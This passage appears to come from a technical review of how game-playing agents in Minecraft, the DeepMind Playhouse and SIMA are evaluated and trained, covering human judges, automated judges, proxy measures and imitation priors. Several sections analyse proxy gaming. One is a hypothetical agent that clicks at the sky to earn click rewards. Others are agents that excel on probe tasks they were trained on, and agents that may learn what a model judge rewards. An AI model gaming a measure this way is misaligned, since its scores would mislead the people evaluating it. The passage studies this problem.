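For the waterfall task, they ticked boxes for whether the player had made a waterfall and whether it had ended the recording looking at its own waterfall. They then chose which player had moved more efficiently, found a better location, taken a better picture and seemed more human. The pen task had six tick-box questions, such as whether the animals could escape and whether the pen stood next to a house. The house task had one tick-box question, about harm to the village, and seven comparative questions,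 including which house better matched the village's style.

These answers showed that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as humans did but chose poor sites and took poor pictures. On the cave task, the judges thought the same agent searched reasonably well and went to places where caves were likely, yet it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the problem. A team could act on that information, whereas a low rating for caves would only have shown that something was wrong.

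The two experts beat the learning agents on every question. The random agent did well on the question about harm because random actions rarely damage anything. Milani and colleagues use its scores to check the judges. If the random agent does well on any question other than harm, something is wrong with the answers. Its result also shows that the answers about harm can be misleading on their own, since an agent can avoid all harm by not attempting the task.

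### Cheap measures and their limits

Each human answer costs $5, so a team cannot ask people to judge every version of an agent during training. *BEDD* suggests quick measures that a program can compute from the recorded key presses and mouse clicks. The number of time steps with a movement key pressed indicates how far an agent has walked, and the number of right clicks indicates how many blocks it has placed. People right-clicked about 180 times when building a house and between 20 and 40 times when making a waterfall or a pen, so an agent that never right-clicks has probably not built anything.

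Milani and colleagues warn against training an agent on such measures because they are easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for right clicks could stand still and click at the sky. The measures can mislead even when no agent is trained on them. The dataset counts a human demonstration as successful if the player ended it by pressing escape before dying or running out of time, and 95 per cent of the demonstrations met this standard. One of the successes on the cave task lasted less than two seconds and was probably a misclick. In 67 other recordings, the player found a cave, did not press escape, and went to look for more.

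The tone of the judges' justifications was no better as a measure. Milani and colleagues used a program to classify the justifications as positive, neutral or negative. About 74 per cent of those for comparisons with GoUp were positive, against 63 per cent for comparisons with the random agent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two agents were far apart in the ranking based on the judges' choices.

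### Automated judges

A vision-language model is a more promising substitute for a human judge because it can watch the recording. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) built such a judge for a collection of 3,452 Minecraft tasks. Their 2025 conference version used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

GPT-4o judges the recordings in two steps. It first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then receives these criteria and every 30th frame of the video, or one frame every 1.5 seconds. For each heading, it looks for evidence in the frames and gives one of five marks from 0 to 1. To compare two recordings, the software checks which has the higher mark. In early tests, the model did worse when it marked videos without written criteria.

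Zheng and colleagues had 20 experienced Minecraft players judge recordings of people and agents on 60 tasks. On 236 pairs for which the players had named a winner, they used the F1 score to measure agreement with the players. This score combines two kinds of error and is 100 when there are none. It averaged 84.0 across types of task, with 100 for survival and exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting. MineCLIP, an earlier network trained to match Minecraft videos with text, averaged 34.6. The 91.5 reported in the paper's abstract is the average over the six headings. BASALT judges were asked which player did the task better, so the 84.0 is the closer equivalent.

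The pairs were easier to judge than BASALT's, because Zheng and colleagues had left out every pair that the players called a tie or equally bad. BASALT's judges called a draw in more than a third of their comparisons. A judge for a BASALT-style ranking would have to recognise pairs that people would call a draw, instead of always picking a winner.

A second test provides stronger support for using GPT-4o as a judge. Players also marked single recordings under the six headings. For progress, the correlation between their marks and GPT-4o's was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect, and the correlation between two players who marked the same recording was 0.83. Agreement was lower for creativity, at 0.63 and 0.69 respectively. GPT-4o therefore agreed with players almost as well as they agreed with each other. The BASALT papers do not report how often two human judges agree on the same pair of videos,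 so a model that tries to predict their choices cannot be compared with human agreement in this way.

Whether this is good enough to rank agents depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B in 60 per cent of pairs, and a model's choices match theirs in 84 per cent. If its mistakes are random, it will choose A in about 57 per cent of pairs. The order is still correct, and researchers can make up for the smaller gap with more comparisons, since Zheng and colleagues found their judge to be about eight times cheaper than people. But if all the mistakes favour B, perhaps because B builds large, showy houses in the wrong style, the model will choose A in only 44 per cent of pairs. It will then rank B above A, and more comparisons will make that wrong order look more certain.

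Work outside Minecraft has since found higher agreement between model judges and people. *AgencyBench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks, including making games and web pages, and uses model judges for qualities such as the look of a game, one of which works from screenshots and recordings. On 50 tasks, the model's scores and those of four human experts had a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts used the same written scoring guides as the model, so the result shows that the model applied the guides much as people did. Someone would still have to write a guide for judging whether a waterfall is beautiful, and people who judged the pictures without the guide might disagree with it.

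## Measuring how well an agent follows open-ended instructions

BASALT's comparisons rank agents but don't show how often an agent succeeds. A Playhouse session consists of several short requests, so DeepMind could measure success as the share of requests an agent carried out. The most direct way to find that share is to have people play with the agent and judge it. This is slow, so the team also used three substitutes: the probability the agent assigns to recorded human actions, scripted probe tasks, and the Standardised Test Suite (STS). *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares all four measures and treats live play as the standard the substitutes should match.

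### Live tests with people

In a live test, a person plays the setter for five minutes with the agent as solver, then reports whether the agent did what it was asked. DeepMind ran about 2,200 of these episodes for each agent, averaging 3.5 instructions each. Testing one agent therefore involved about 7,700 instructions and took 183 hours of human time, or four and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

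The setters choose the instructions, so no two agents take the same test. DeepMind noticed that people gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which hides part of the difference in ability. In an invented example, agent A carries out 90 per cent of easy requests and 60 per cent of hard ones, while agent B carries out 80 and 40 per cent. If half of the requests are hard for both agents, A scores 75 per cent and B scores 60. If people see B struggling and make only a fifth of its requests hard, B scores 72 per cent and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The paper gives no estimate of the real effect.

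According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the setters made the same kinds of request of the agent as they had made of human partners, and did not search for failures. The success rates therefore apply to cooperative users.

A live test also requires an agent that can keep up with a person. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half the necessary speed, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow to test live. This was an obstacle because larger agents tended to perform better.

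### Log-probability on human recordings

The measure that takes the least effort is the log-probability the agent assigns to the human's actions, averaged over recordings held back from training. Behavioural cloning maximises the same log-probability on the training recordings. Software computes the measure during training, without anyone having to watch the agent.

This quantity gives every action the same weight, and players in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69 per cent of the time on average, so it depends heavily on predicting when a person does nothing. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, including 690 null actions and the one grasp that picks up the requested object. If a new version of the agent raises the probability of each null action from 0.95 to 0.96, the total rises by 690 × ln(0.96/0.95), or 7.2. If it also lowers the probability of the grasp from 0.5 to 0.01, the total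 falls by only ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9. The total is then 3.3 higher, even though the agent is much less likely to pick up the object.

DeepMind saw a mismatch of this kind when it trained MIA, its 2021 imitation agent. After a while, MIA's predictions of what people would type got worse on the held-back recordings but kept improving on the training recordings. Researchers usually stop training when this happens. But the agents that DeepMind trained for longer always did better with people than the agents it stopped at the best point on the held-back recordings. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved the log-probability but made the agent's behaviour worse.

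### Scripted probe tasks

In a scripted probe task, software generates an instruction such as "Put the X near the Y" using objects in the house, the agent tries to carry it out, and a hand-written program checks whether it succeeded. DeepMind used six of these tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, positioning one object near another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. Once the programs are written, nobody has to score the tests by hand, and a low score on one task points to a specific weakness.

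Writing the programs was difficult even for such simple requests. The team had to decide what counts as lifting and anticipate how an agent might phrase an answer. An agent looking at a blue object can correctly answer "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", but a program that accepts only "blue" will mark all three wrong. MIA scored poorly on the colour task partly for this reason. When DeepMind corrected the scoring of the counting task, the score changed by up to 30 per cent for the same agent.

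Even perfect programs would cover only a small part of what people ask for. In the Playhouse recordings, one setter told the solver to pick any object and use it to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock. None of the six tasks resembles this. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* also points out that someone could design an agent that excels at a movement task but cannot produce language, which would make it a poor partner for most purposes.

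### The Standardised Test Suite

The STS still uses a human judge but replaces the live setter with a recording. DeepMind chose scenarios from a month of recorded play between people that it had not used for training. It picked 16 categories of request, mostly based on the prompts given to setters, and ten scenarios for each. The researchers used their own intuition about difficulty to include both easy and hard scenarios in every category.

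In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. The software restores the original house and replays the start of the recording. During the replay, the agent receives everything the human solver saw and read, while its robot repeats the human's actions. At a fixed moment, such as the end of the instruction, the agent takes control for a set length of time.

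The software records the result, which DeepMind calls a continuation. It runs each scenario ten times because the agent draws its actions at random and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The 160 scenarios produce 1,600 continuations per agent.

People then watch the videos and place a single marker at the first moment of success or failure. In one continuation of the candle scenario, the agent picked up the pillow and touched the right candle with it. In another, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it, which the judge marked as a failure. An agent's score is the percentage of continuations marked as successes.

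The STS is more than six times as fast as live testing because judges can skip through a video and don't have to think up requests. Evaluating an agent takes at most 31 hours of human time, or a little over a minute per continuation. DeepMind could test 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25 per cent fewer annotators. It used the suite to test more than 500 agents, and testing them live would have taken about 92,000 hours.

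Repeating each scenario ten times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't add new scenarios. If all 1,600 continuations were independent, a score of 60 per cent would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If an agent always succeeded or always failed on a given scenario, there would be only 160 independent results, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The uncertainty about how an agent would do on new scenarios of the same kind lies between these figures.

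The score can also be misleading within a category. DeepMind tested an agent that received no images, and it still did reasonably well on questions because it could guess "yes" or "no" and had learned from the recordings which answers were common. It failed almost completely on instructions that required movement. DeepMind reported separate scores for questions and instructions, but did not correct either for guessing.

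### Mistakes by judges and by human players

To check the judges, DeepMind mixed in videos for which it already knew the correct answer. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures, was close to 90 per cent. If they are right 90 per cent of the time on both, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ will receive a score of

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

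An agent that succeeds half the time scores 50 per cent, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 74. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24 but the order stays the same, as also happens when an automated judge in Minecraft makes random mistakes. Recording more continuations doesn't restore the gap, because judges make mistakes about those too.

Human players averaged about 73 per cent on the STS, while experts came close to 100. To find out why, DeepMind reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them. In 25 of those the player had not tried, and in the rest the player was clumsy or ran out of time. The other 41 came from the judging. Judges made mistakes in 11 and were too strict in 15, and the last 15 involved ambiguous answers, often about shades of pink or off-white.

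By 2022 the best agents had reached the average human score on this suite. That average includes people who did nothing, so matching it is a much weaker result than matching someone who is trying. The same caution applies to any score given as a percentage of human performance, including DeepMind's figure of 92 per cent. That figure comes from live tests, however, where players may have been more attentive.

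### What the STS leaves out

After the agent takes control, the recorded setter does nothing, because the agent may act differently from the human solver and the setter's original words and movements would then no longer fit. If the agent asks which of two balls the setter means, it gets no answer. The suite therefore can't test a conversation or a task such as handing over an object. DeepMind considered splitting conversations into single turns, which it thought would probably not be very realistic, or having a trained agent play the setter.

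The method also requires restoring the house to its exact state at the takeover point in the recording. This took a lot of engineering in a simulator and is probably impossible outside one. DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the annotation tools, so other researchers could copy the design but not run the same test.

### Agreement with live tests

DeepMind compared the substitute measures by ranking variants of MIA with each one and calculating the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the ranking from live tests. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

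| Measure | Human time per agent | Correlation with live tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | None | 0.46 | Rare, decisive actions hardly count |
| Scripted probe tasks | None after the scripting | 0.64 | Covers few requests |
| STS | At most 31 hours | 0.81 | No setter to respond to the agent |
| Live tests | About 183 hours | – | Setters adapt their requests to the agent |

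Log-probability mainly helped identify bad agents, because many of the good ones had almost the same value. The STS is clearly a good guide to the live ranking, but its advantage over the probe tasks is less certain than it looks in the table and could be small. The published significance levels imply that the first two correlations are based on about 19 agents. If the third is too, the rough 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.92 for the STS and 0.26 to 0.85 for the probe tasks.

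When a substitute for live testing ranks agents differently from the live tests, it may be detecting a real difference that the live tests missed. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind compared agents trained with replayed human setters against agents trained with an artificial setter. The two groups did equally well in live tests and on an STS with easier instructions. But the agents trained with an artificial setter did significantly worse on a new suite of 162 harder scenarios, taken from episodes in which people had been told to challenge the agent.

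### Training agents on the probe tasks

In another experiment from the same November 2022 paper, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to further train agents that had learned by imitation. The agents trained on the six probe tasks, with the tasks' own success checks as the reward. They did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged them on the 162 challenging scenarios. Typical requests in those scenarios were to build a tower from white objects in the living room, or to put the circular objects into a green bin.

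The correlation of 0.64 between the probe tasks and live tests came from agents that were not trained on the probe tasks. Among those agents, better language understanding or better control of the robot would presumably raise both scores. An agent trained on the probe tasks can also raise its probe score by getting good at just six kinds of request. A proxy can therefore be a fair test of agents trained for something else but stop being fair once agents are trained on it.

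DeepMind suggests that the agents trained with hand-written rewards could not generalise to the variety of human requests. That would happen even if every check were perfect, so the experiment doesn't show that hand-written rewards teach the wrong behaviour. An agent trained to put one object next to another gets no practice at building towers, however accurately a program scores it. To separate the two explanations, DeepMind would have needed to train another agent on the same six tasks with people judging its success. If that agent had also failed on the 162 scenarios, the cause would be the narrow range of tasks rather than the scripted checks.

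The probe tasks can still be useful as tests despite this result. The agent that DeepMind trained on human marks never received the probe rewards, but it improved on all six probe tasks as well as on the STS, so the probe scores and the human judges agreed in that case.

The STS could fail in the same way if it became a target. DeepMind did not train agents on STS scores, but it used the scores to choose among hundreds of designs, which is a weaker form of optimizing for the test. The team wrote that it would have to keep checking the suite against live tests.

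### SIMA

DeepMind later built SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to follow written instructions in many different games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, including the Playhouse and commercial games such as No Man's Sky. They focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Like the Playhouse team, they found that log-probability was at best weakly related to performance beyond the most basic skills.

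DeepMind judged success in three ways. In its own environments, a program checked the state of the world to see, for example, whether the agent had lifted a green cube. Commercial games don't give access to this information, but some display a message when the player collects wood or enters an area, which software can read from the screen. For everything else, people who had played the game for at least 16 hours watched recordings of the agent, and usually five of them rated each video.

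Collecting several ratings per video reduces the effect of judges' mistakes. If each of five judges is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 99 per cent of the time. The gain is smaller when the request itself is ambiguous, because the judges may all be unsure about the same thing. Abi Raad and colleagues note that this ambiguity may make a perfect score impossible.

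The SIMA researchers also trained a version of the agent that received no instructions, because a scene can reveal the task. An agent that sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board may chop the carrot without understanding the instruction. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, experienced human players succeeded 60 per cent of the time, SIMA 34 per cent and the version without instructions 11 per cent. SIMA's rate is 57 per cent of the human rate. But if an agent can achieve 11 per cent without instructions, SIMA closed only 47 per cent of the gap between that baseline and the human rate.

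The human rate was low partly because the judging was strict. A player could fail for opening an irrelevant menu before doing the task. The judges did not know whether they were watching a person or an agent.

### SIMA 2 and automatic judging

*SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's large language model. The team reports that this agent roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. The team kept the three kinds of evaluation but made the automatic checks stricter. For many tasks, a message now had to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent could not pass by briefly opening the right menu on the way to something else. Some tasks also limited how much the agent could do after finishing, to test whether it recognised that it was done.

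Human judging was still part of the evaluation in December 2025. For tasks that the team could not easily write a program to judge, it collected five independent human ratings per video, as before. The improvement over the first SIMA was about the same on tasks judged by people as on those judged by programs.

That agreement is interesting because SIMA 2's training, like the 2022 experiment, included reinforcement learning with programmed checks. This time the tasks were far more varied. The team put people into random situations in the games, asked them to suggest things to do, and added goals from recordings of human play. That variety may explain why SIMA 2 did not become good only at what programs could check. But SIMA 2 also had Gemini's knowledge of language and a large set of human demonstrations, and the paper does not show how much the reinforcement learning contributed to its success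 in the games.

The team also used Gemini to score recordings of the agent from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Gemini followed a written guide that covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the guide until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of recordings in a small dataset, so people still set the standard but didn't have to judge every attempt. The paper gives no figure for how often Gemini's scores matched people's judgments on recordings outside that dataset.

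With Gemini as the judge, SIMA 2 could practise in a game it had no human demonstrations for. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, it attempted a fixed set of tasks, Gemini scored the attempts, and the team trained the agent on the results. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players. But Gemini also produced these final scores, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from better play and how much from learning what Gemini rewards. Judging the 2022 agents by the probe tasks they had trained on has the same problem.

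A separate test in ASKA depended less on Gemini's scores. The team trained an agent on tasks that Gemini had invented and scored, and then a person gave it instructions for advancing through the game. The agent got much further than SIMA 2 without this training, and built a shelter within an hour.

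## Why both projects started from imitation

DeepMind's agents started by copying recordings of people. The BASALT organisers gave entrants similar recordings and, in 2022, the VPT model, which had been trained by imitation. Both projects used human judgements (comparisons and marks) later, to improve agents that could already do something. An imitation prior is the competence and habits that a policy has from human data before it receives any reward. DeepMind's papers call this a "behavioural prior".

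### Judging an agent that always fails

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the fullest argument for this order. Suppose people watch an agent and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An agent that fails every time gets the same mark whatever it does, so the marks don't show which actions to reinforce. The entropy of the mark sets an upper limit on how much it can reveal about the agent's behaviour. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

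$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p).$$

Judging whether an attempt succeeded can provide an average of 1 bit of information for an agent that succeeds half the time, but only 0.011 bits for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. One judgement of the better agent can therefore be as informative as about 90 judgements of the worse one. Games in the Playroom lasted 55 seconds on average, so a person would have to watch the worse agent live for about 15 hours per success.

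An untrained agent is likely to succeed far less often than once in a thousand tries. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives the odds for a very simple Minecraft task, getting a log while already facing a tree. The player has to hold down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 steps in a row. A policy that has a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step has a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing so. At 20 actions a second, it would need about 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log.

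People can also compare one failure with another, which makes the problem less severe. Christiano's team taught a simulated leg to do backflips this way, starting from random movements. A leg that moves at random falls over in visibly different ways, and some falls look slightly more like a flip than others. It is much harder to compare two untrained agents that fail to put a white robot on a bed, because neither gets near the robot. DeepMind accepted that comparisons could get an untrained agent started, but expected the agent to get stuck early at a level where people could see no improvement. The Atari results from Ibarz's team fit this expectation, since agents trained on preferences without demonstrations made no progress on the two games that were hardest to explore.

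A known result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, describes the difficulty more precisely. It gives the gap between an expert policy $\pi^*$ and the agent's policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

$V$ is the average value each policy achieves, and $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert is in situation $s$. The bracket is how much more often the expert chooses action $a$ there than the agent does. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value the agent would get if it took that action and then followed its own policy.

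The gap depends on what the agent would do in the situations an expert gets into, such as standing beside the bed holding the white robot. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so nobody can give it feedback on what to do next. But if the agent chose every action with the same probability as the expert, all the brackets would be zero and the gap would disappear. Behavioural cloning tries to match the expert's probabilities directly.

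In the Playhouse, people also had to keep thinking of things to ask. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* predicts that people will be more willing to continue with an agent that shows rudimentary intelligence. DeepMind did not test this by giving people an untrained agent, but it did observe that people made easier requests of weaker agents, which is consistent with the prediction. An agent that could do nothing would probably get feedback on a very narrow range of requests.

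DeepMind tested a learned reward without cloning on the task of putting a named object on the bed. The reward came from a GAIL discriminator, a network trained to distinguish human behaviour from the agent's. The agent trained on this reward alone never got better than its random starting point, even with 40,498 successful human attempts to learn from. A cloned agent put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. An agent trained with both cloning and the discriminator's reward did reasonably well. The task was simple and the reward did not come from human judgements, but the experiment supports the view that a learned reward is better at improving a prior than at replacing one.

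### Where cloning falls short

A cloned policy learns what to do only in situations that people got into. When it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next action is likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the total loss grows with $\varepsilon T^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step and $T$ is the number of steps. If the policy could recover from each mistake immediately, the loss would grow only with $\varepsilon T$.

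Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps and never recovers. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it loses about 48 steps on average, or 5 per cent. In an episode of 7,800 steps, the average length of a human attempt at the Minecraft house, it loses about 2,400, or 31 per cent. Assuming it never recovers is pessimistic, because people also make mistakes and the recordings show how they correct them. But the calculation shows why cloning might be good enough for short requests in the Playhouse and still fail at building a Minecraft house.

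Cloned agents can also exaggerate human habits. Baker's team found that Minecraft players pressed nothing and left the mouse still in 35 per cent of steps, while early cloned models often did nothing in more than 95 per cent. Presumably this happened because the picture hardly changes during a pause, and the most likely action after doing nothing is to do nothing again. The team removed idle frames from the training data, and the models then crafted more items.

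*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, in the Playhouse, a cloned agent's success at putting one object next to another levelled off after about 700,000 updates. Reinforcement learning on a reward model, with the cloning loss still in place, roughly doubled its success rate. Even a cloned agent with 165 million parameters did worse than an agent with 71 million that had also learned from the reward model.

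In the Playroom, each doubling of the recorded data raised scores on the scripted probe tasks by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size requires twice as many new recordings as the one before.

### The Playroom agent

DeepMind's 2020 agent learned from about two years of play between pairs of people, in which a setter typed instructions for a solver to carry out. The setters typed 320,144 different instructions. They worked from 24 basic prompts, which gave DeepMind some control over the words and skills in the data. One setter, apparently looking at a red aeroplane, asked for "the object next to the magenta table", and DeepMind counted it as a success when the solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table.

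The agent received a picture of 96 by 72 pixels and any text the players had typed. One network turned the picture into a grid of vectors. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, then combined these with vectors for the words. The result went into a memory network, which let earlier observations influence the next action. Separate parts of the policy then chose mouse movements, keys and words, with the words drawn from a vocabulary of about 550.

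DeepMind added three things to cloning. The first was a pair of auxiliary losses, extra prediction tasks that improve what the network learns about its input. The agent had to predict whether a picture and an instruction came from the same game, and which coloured objects were in view. The second was interactive training, in which the agent played both setter and solver, and a GAIL discriminator rewarded the solver. The third was setter replay. The artificial setter gave useless instructions early in training, so in half of the interactive training games the software restored a recorded room and repeated what the human setter had done.

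People then watched recordings of the solvers and judged whether they had succeeded:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% |
| The same, with interactive training | 47% |
| The same, with setter replay | 57% |
| Human players | Over 90% |

Agents that lacked either pictures or text succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, so the full agents were not just guessing from habit. With live human setters, the best agent succeeded in 59 per cent of games. By the entropy formula, a judgement of whether an agent succeeded can carry up to 0.99 bits if the agent succeeds 57 per cent of the time, and up to 0.72 bits at the 20 per cent rate of the agent trained by cloning alone. Cloning had therefore already removed most of the exploration problem, though the agent was still a poor partner.

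The agent could also combine things it had learned separately. DeepMind removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes with an orange duck in the room, but kept episodes with other orange objects and ducks of other colours. An agent trained on the remaining data could lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one trained on all the data. An agent that starts with this ability can attempt requests that no demonstrator carried out, which gives people attempts to judge.

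### MIA

MIA learned from the nearly three years of Playhouse recordings, and its training was simpler. DeepMind dropped the discriminator, the artificial setter and the loss that required information from inside the simulator. Only cloning and the matching of pictures with text remained. The matching loss is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_t \Big[\ln D(v_{n,t}, \ell_{n,t}) + \ln\big(1 - D(v_{n,t}, \ell_{n',t})\big)\Big].$$

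Here $v_{n,t}$ is the picture at step $t$ of recording $n$, $\ell_{n,t}$ is the text that goes with it, and $\ell_{n',t}$ is the text from another of the $B$ recordings in the same training batch. $D$ is the network's estimate of the probability that picture and text belong together. The first term is small when $D$ is close to 1 for matching pairs, and the second is small when $D$ is close to 0 for mismatched pairs. To tell "lift a red robot" from "lift a blue duck", the network has to learn what robots, ducks and colours look like. This is self-supervised learning, because the recordings already show which pictures and texts belong together, so nobody has to label them. Adding these two terms slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

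MIA had 57 million parameters and an architecture much like its predecessor's. The main change was that it observed its surroundings only 3.75 times a second and chose eight consecutive movements each time. Agents without this change, or without the matching loss, did clearly worse. DeepMind was unsure why fewer observations helped. One possibility is that consecutive images differ more, so the agent gets fewer nearly identical inputs that require different actions.

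In live tests, MIA succeeded in over 70 per cent of interactions, which was 75 per cent of the human rate. (The paper's abstract gives 75 per cent as MIA's own success rate.) MIA's rate isn't directly comparable with the 59 per cent from the Playroom, where the rooms and requests were different. But when DeepMind trained MIA on the old Playroom data, MIA beat the earlier cloned agent on the probe tasks by 20 per cent on average, even though that agent had used information from the simulator.

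The prior also meant that later teaching needed little new human data. Drums were new to MIA, but it learned to lift one and name its colour from less than 12 hours of new human play. With about one hour of new demonstrations, it came close to its best performance at "clearing" a table or shelf. DeepMind mixed the new recordings with the old ones, so these figures apply to an agent that keeps training on its earlier data.

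### How VPT learned from online videos

People have posted a huge number of Minecraft videos online, but cloning needs both the picture and the action, and the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker's team at OpenAI solved this by training one model to infer the actions and another to imitate them.

The researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes 128 consecutive frames and infers the action at each one. The model can use frames from after the action as well as before it. If the inventory screen is open in the next frame, for example, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. A policy's task is harder because it must predict what a player will do next without information about the player's plans. On recordings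 not used in training, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly and explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movements.

The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They wanted only footage of the normal survival game, without channel logos or the player's face on the screen. Contractors sorted 8,800 images into clean and unclean, and a classifier trained on these images reduced the collection to about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled all the remaining video with actions.

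Finally, the team trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the labelled videos by ordinary behavioural cloning, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The policy could chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by stacking blocks under its feet. It was still much less productive than the human contractors, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against their 5.44.

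After further cloning on about 420 hours of recordings of contractors building simple houses, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools. The benefit of this extra step kept growing with longer training on the web videos, even after the original model's play had stopped improving. A prior can therefore contain useful knowledge that its behaviour doesn't yet show.

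The team estimated that 100 hours of contractor recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of its results. VPT learned only to continue a game as a typical player might, and it could not follow instructions. In a preliminary experiment, adding the videos' commentary as an input made the model only weakly steerable. BASALT entrants who used VPT had to find their own ways to direct it towards a waterfall or a pen.

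### The penalty for leaving the prior

Baker's team also used VPT as a starting point for reinforcement learning, to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Proficient players usually take more than 20. A program rewarded the agent for 15 kinds of item on the way, with higher rewards for later ones. Under the published values, an agent could earn 24 points for everything before the first diamond, 8/3 points for each diamond and 8 for each pickaxe.

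The team added a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of the original VPT model. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{pt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the total reward the policy $\pi_\theta$ can expect, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds, counts for 37 per cent of its value. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and $\rho$ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are in a given situation:

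$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{pt}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

Suppose the pretrained policy opens a furnace in front of it with probability 0.1 and does something else with probability 0.9. If training lowers the 0.1 to 0.05, the divergence is only 0.02. If training lowers it to 0.001, the divergence is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore lets training make an action less likely but strongly discourages eliminating it.

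The agent earns its first rewards for wood, long before a furnace is of any use, so without a penalty, training on wood can overwrite what the network has learned about furnaces, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The penalty also guides exploration, because an agent that hasn't yet learned which actions earn rewards will do what a player might do instead of pressing buttons at random.

A high $\rho$ kept the agent from improving, and a low one did not protect its skills. The team therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied $\rho$ by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, lowering it to about 0.03.

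| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Close to 0 | Sticks, occasionally |
| VPT | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| VPT with further cloning on beginners' videos | No | At most 4 | Crafting tables |
| VPT with further cloning on beginners' videos | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxes |

The random policy never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which doesn't require holding the button as long. Plain VPT got stuck at smelting iron, probably because it almost never smelted any by chance, even with the right materials. So the exploration problem remains with a prior, but it appears later in the task.

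The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The contractors, given the same ten minutes, made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent and a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent. An agent trained from the same starting policy without the penalty got only the four items it could already get before reinforcement learning. The team ran each experiment once, and the run without a penalty needed a lower learning rate to make any progress. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from steadier training rather than from helping the agent remember skills, but the difference is too large to dismiss as a tuning detail.

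### The Dreamer agents

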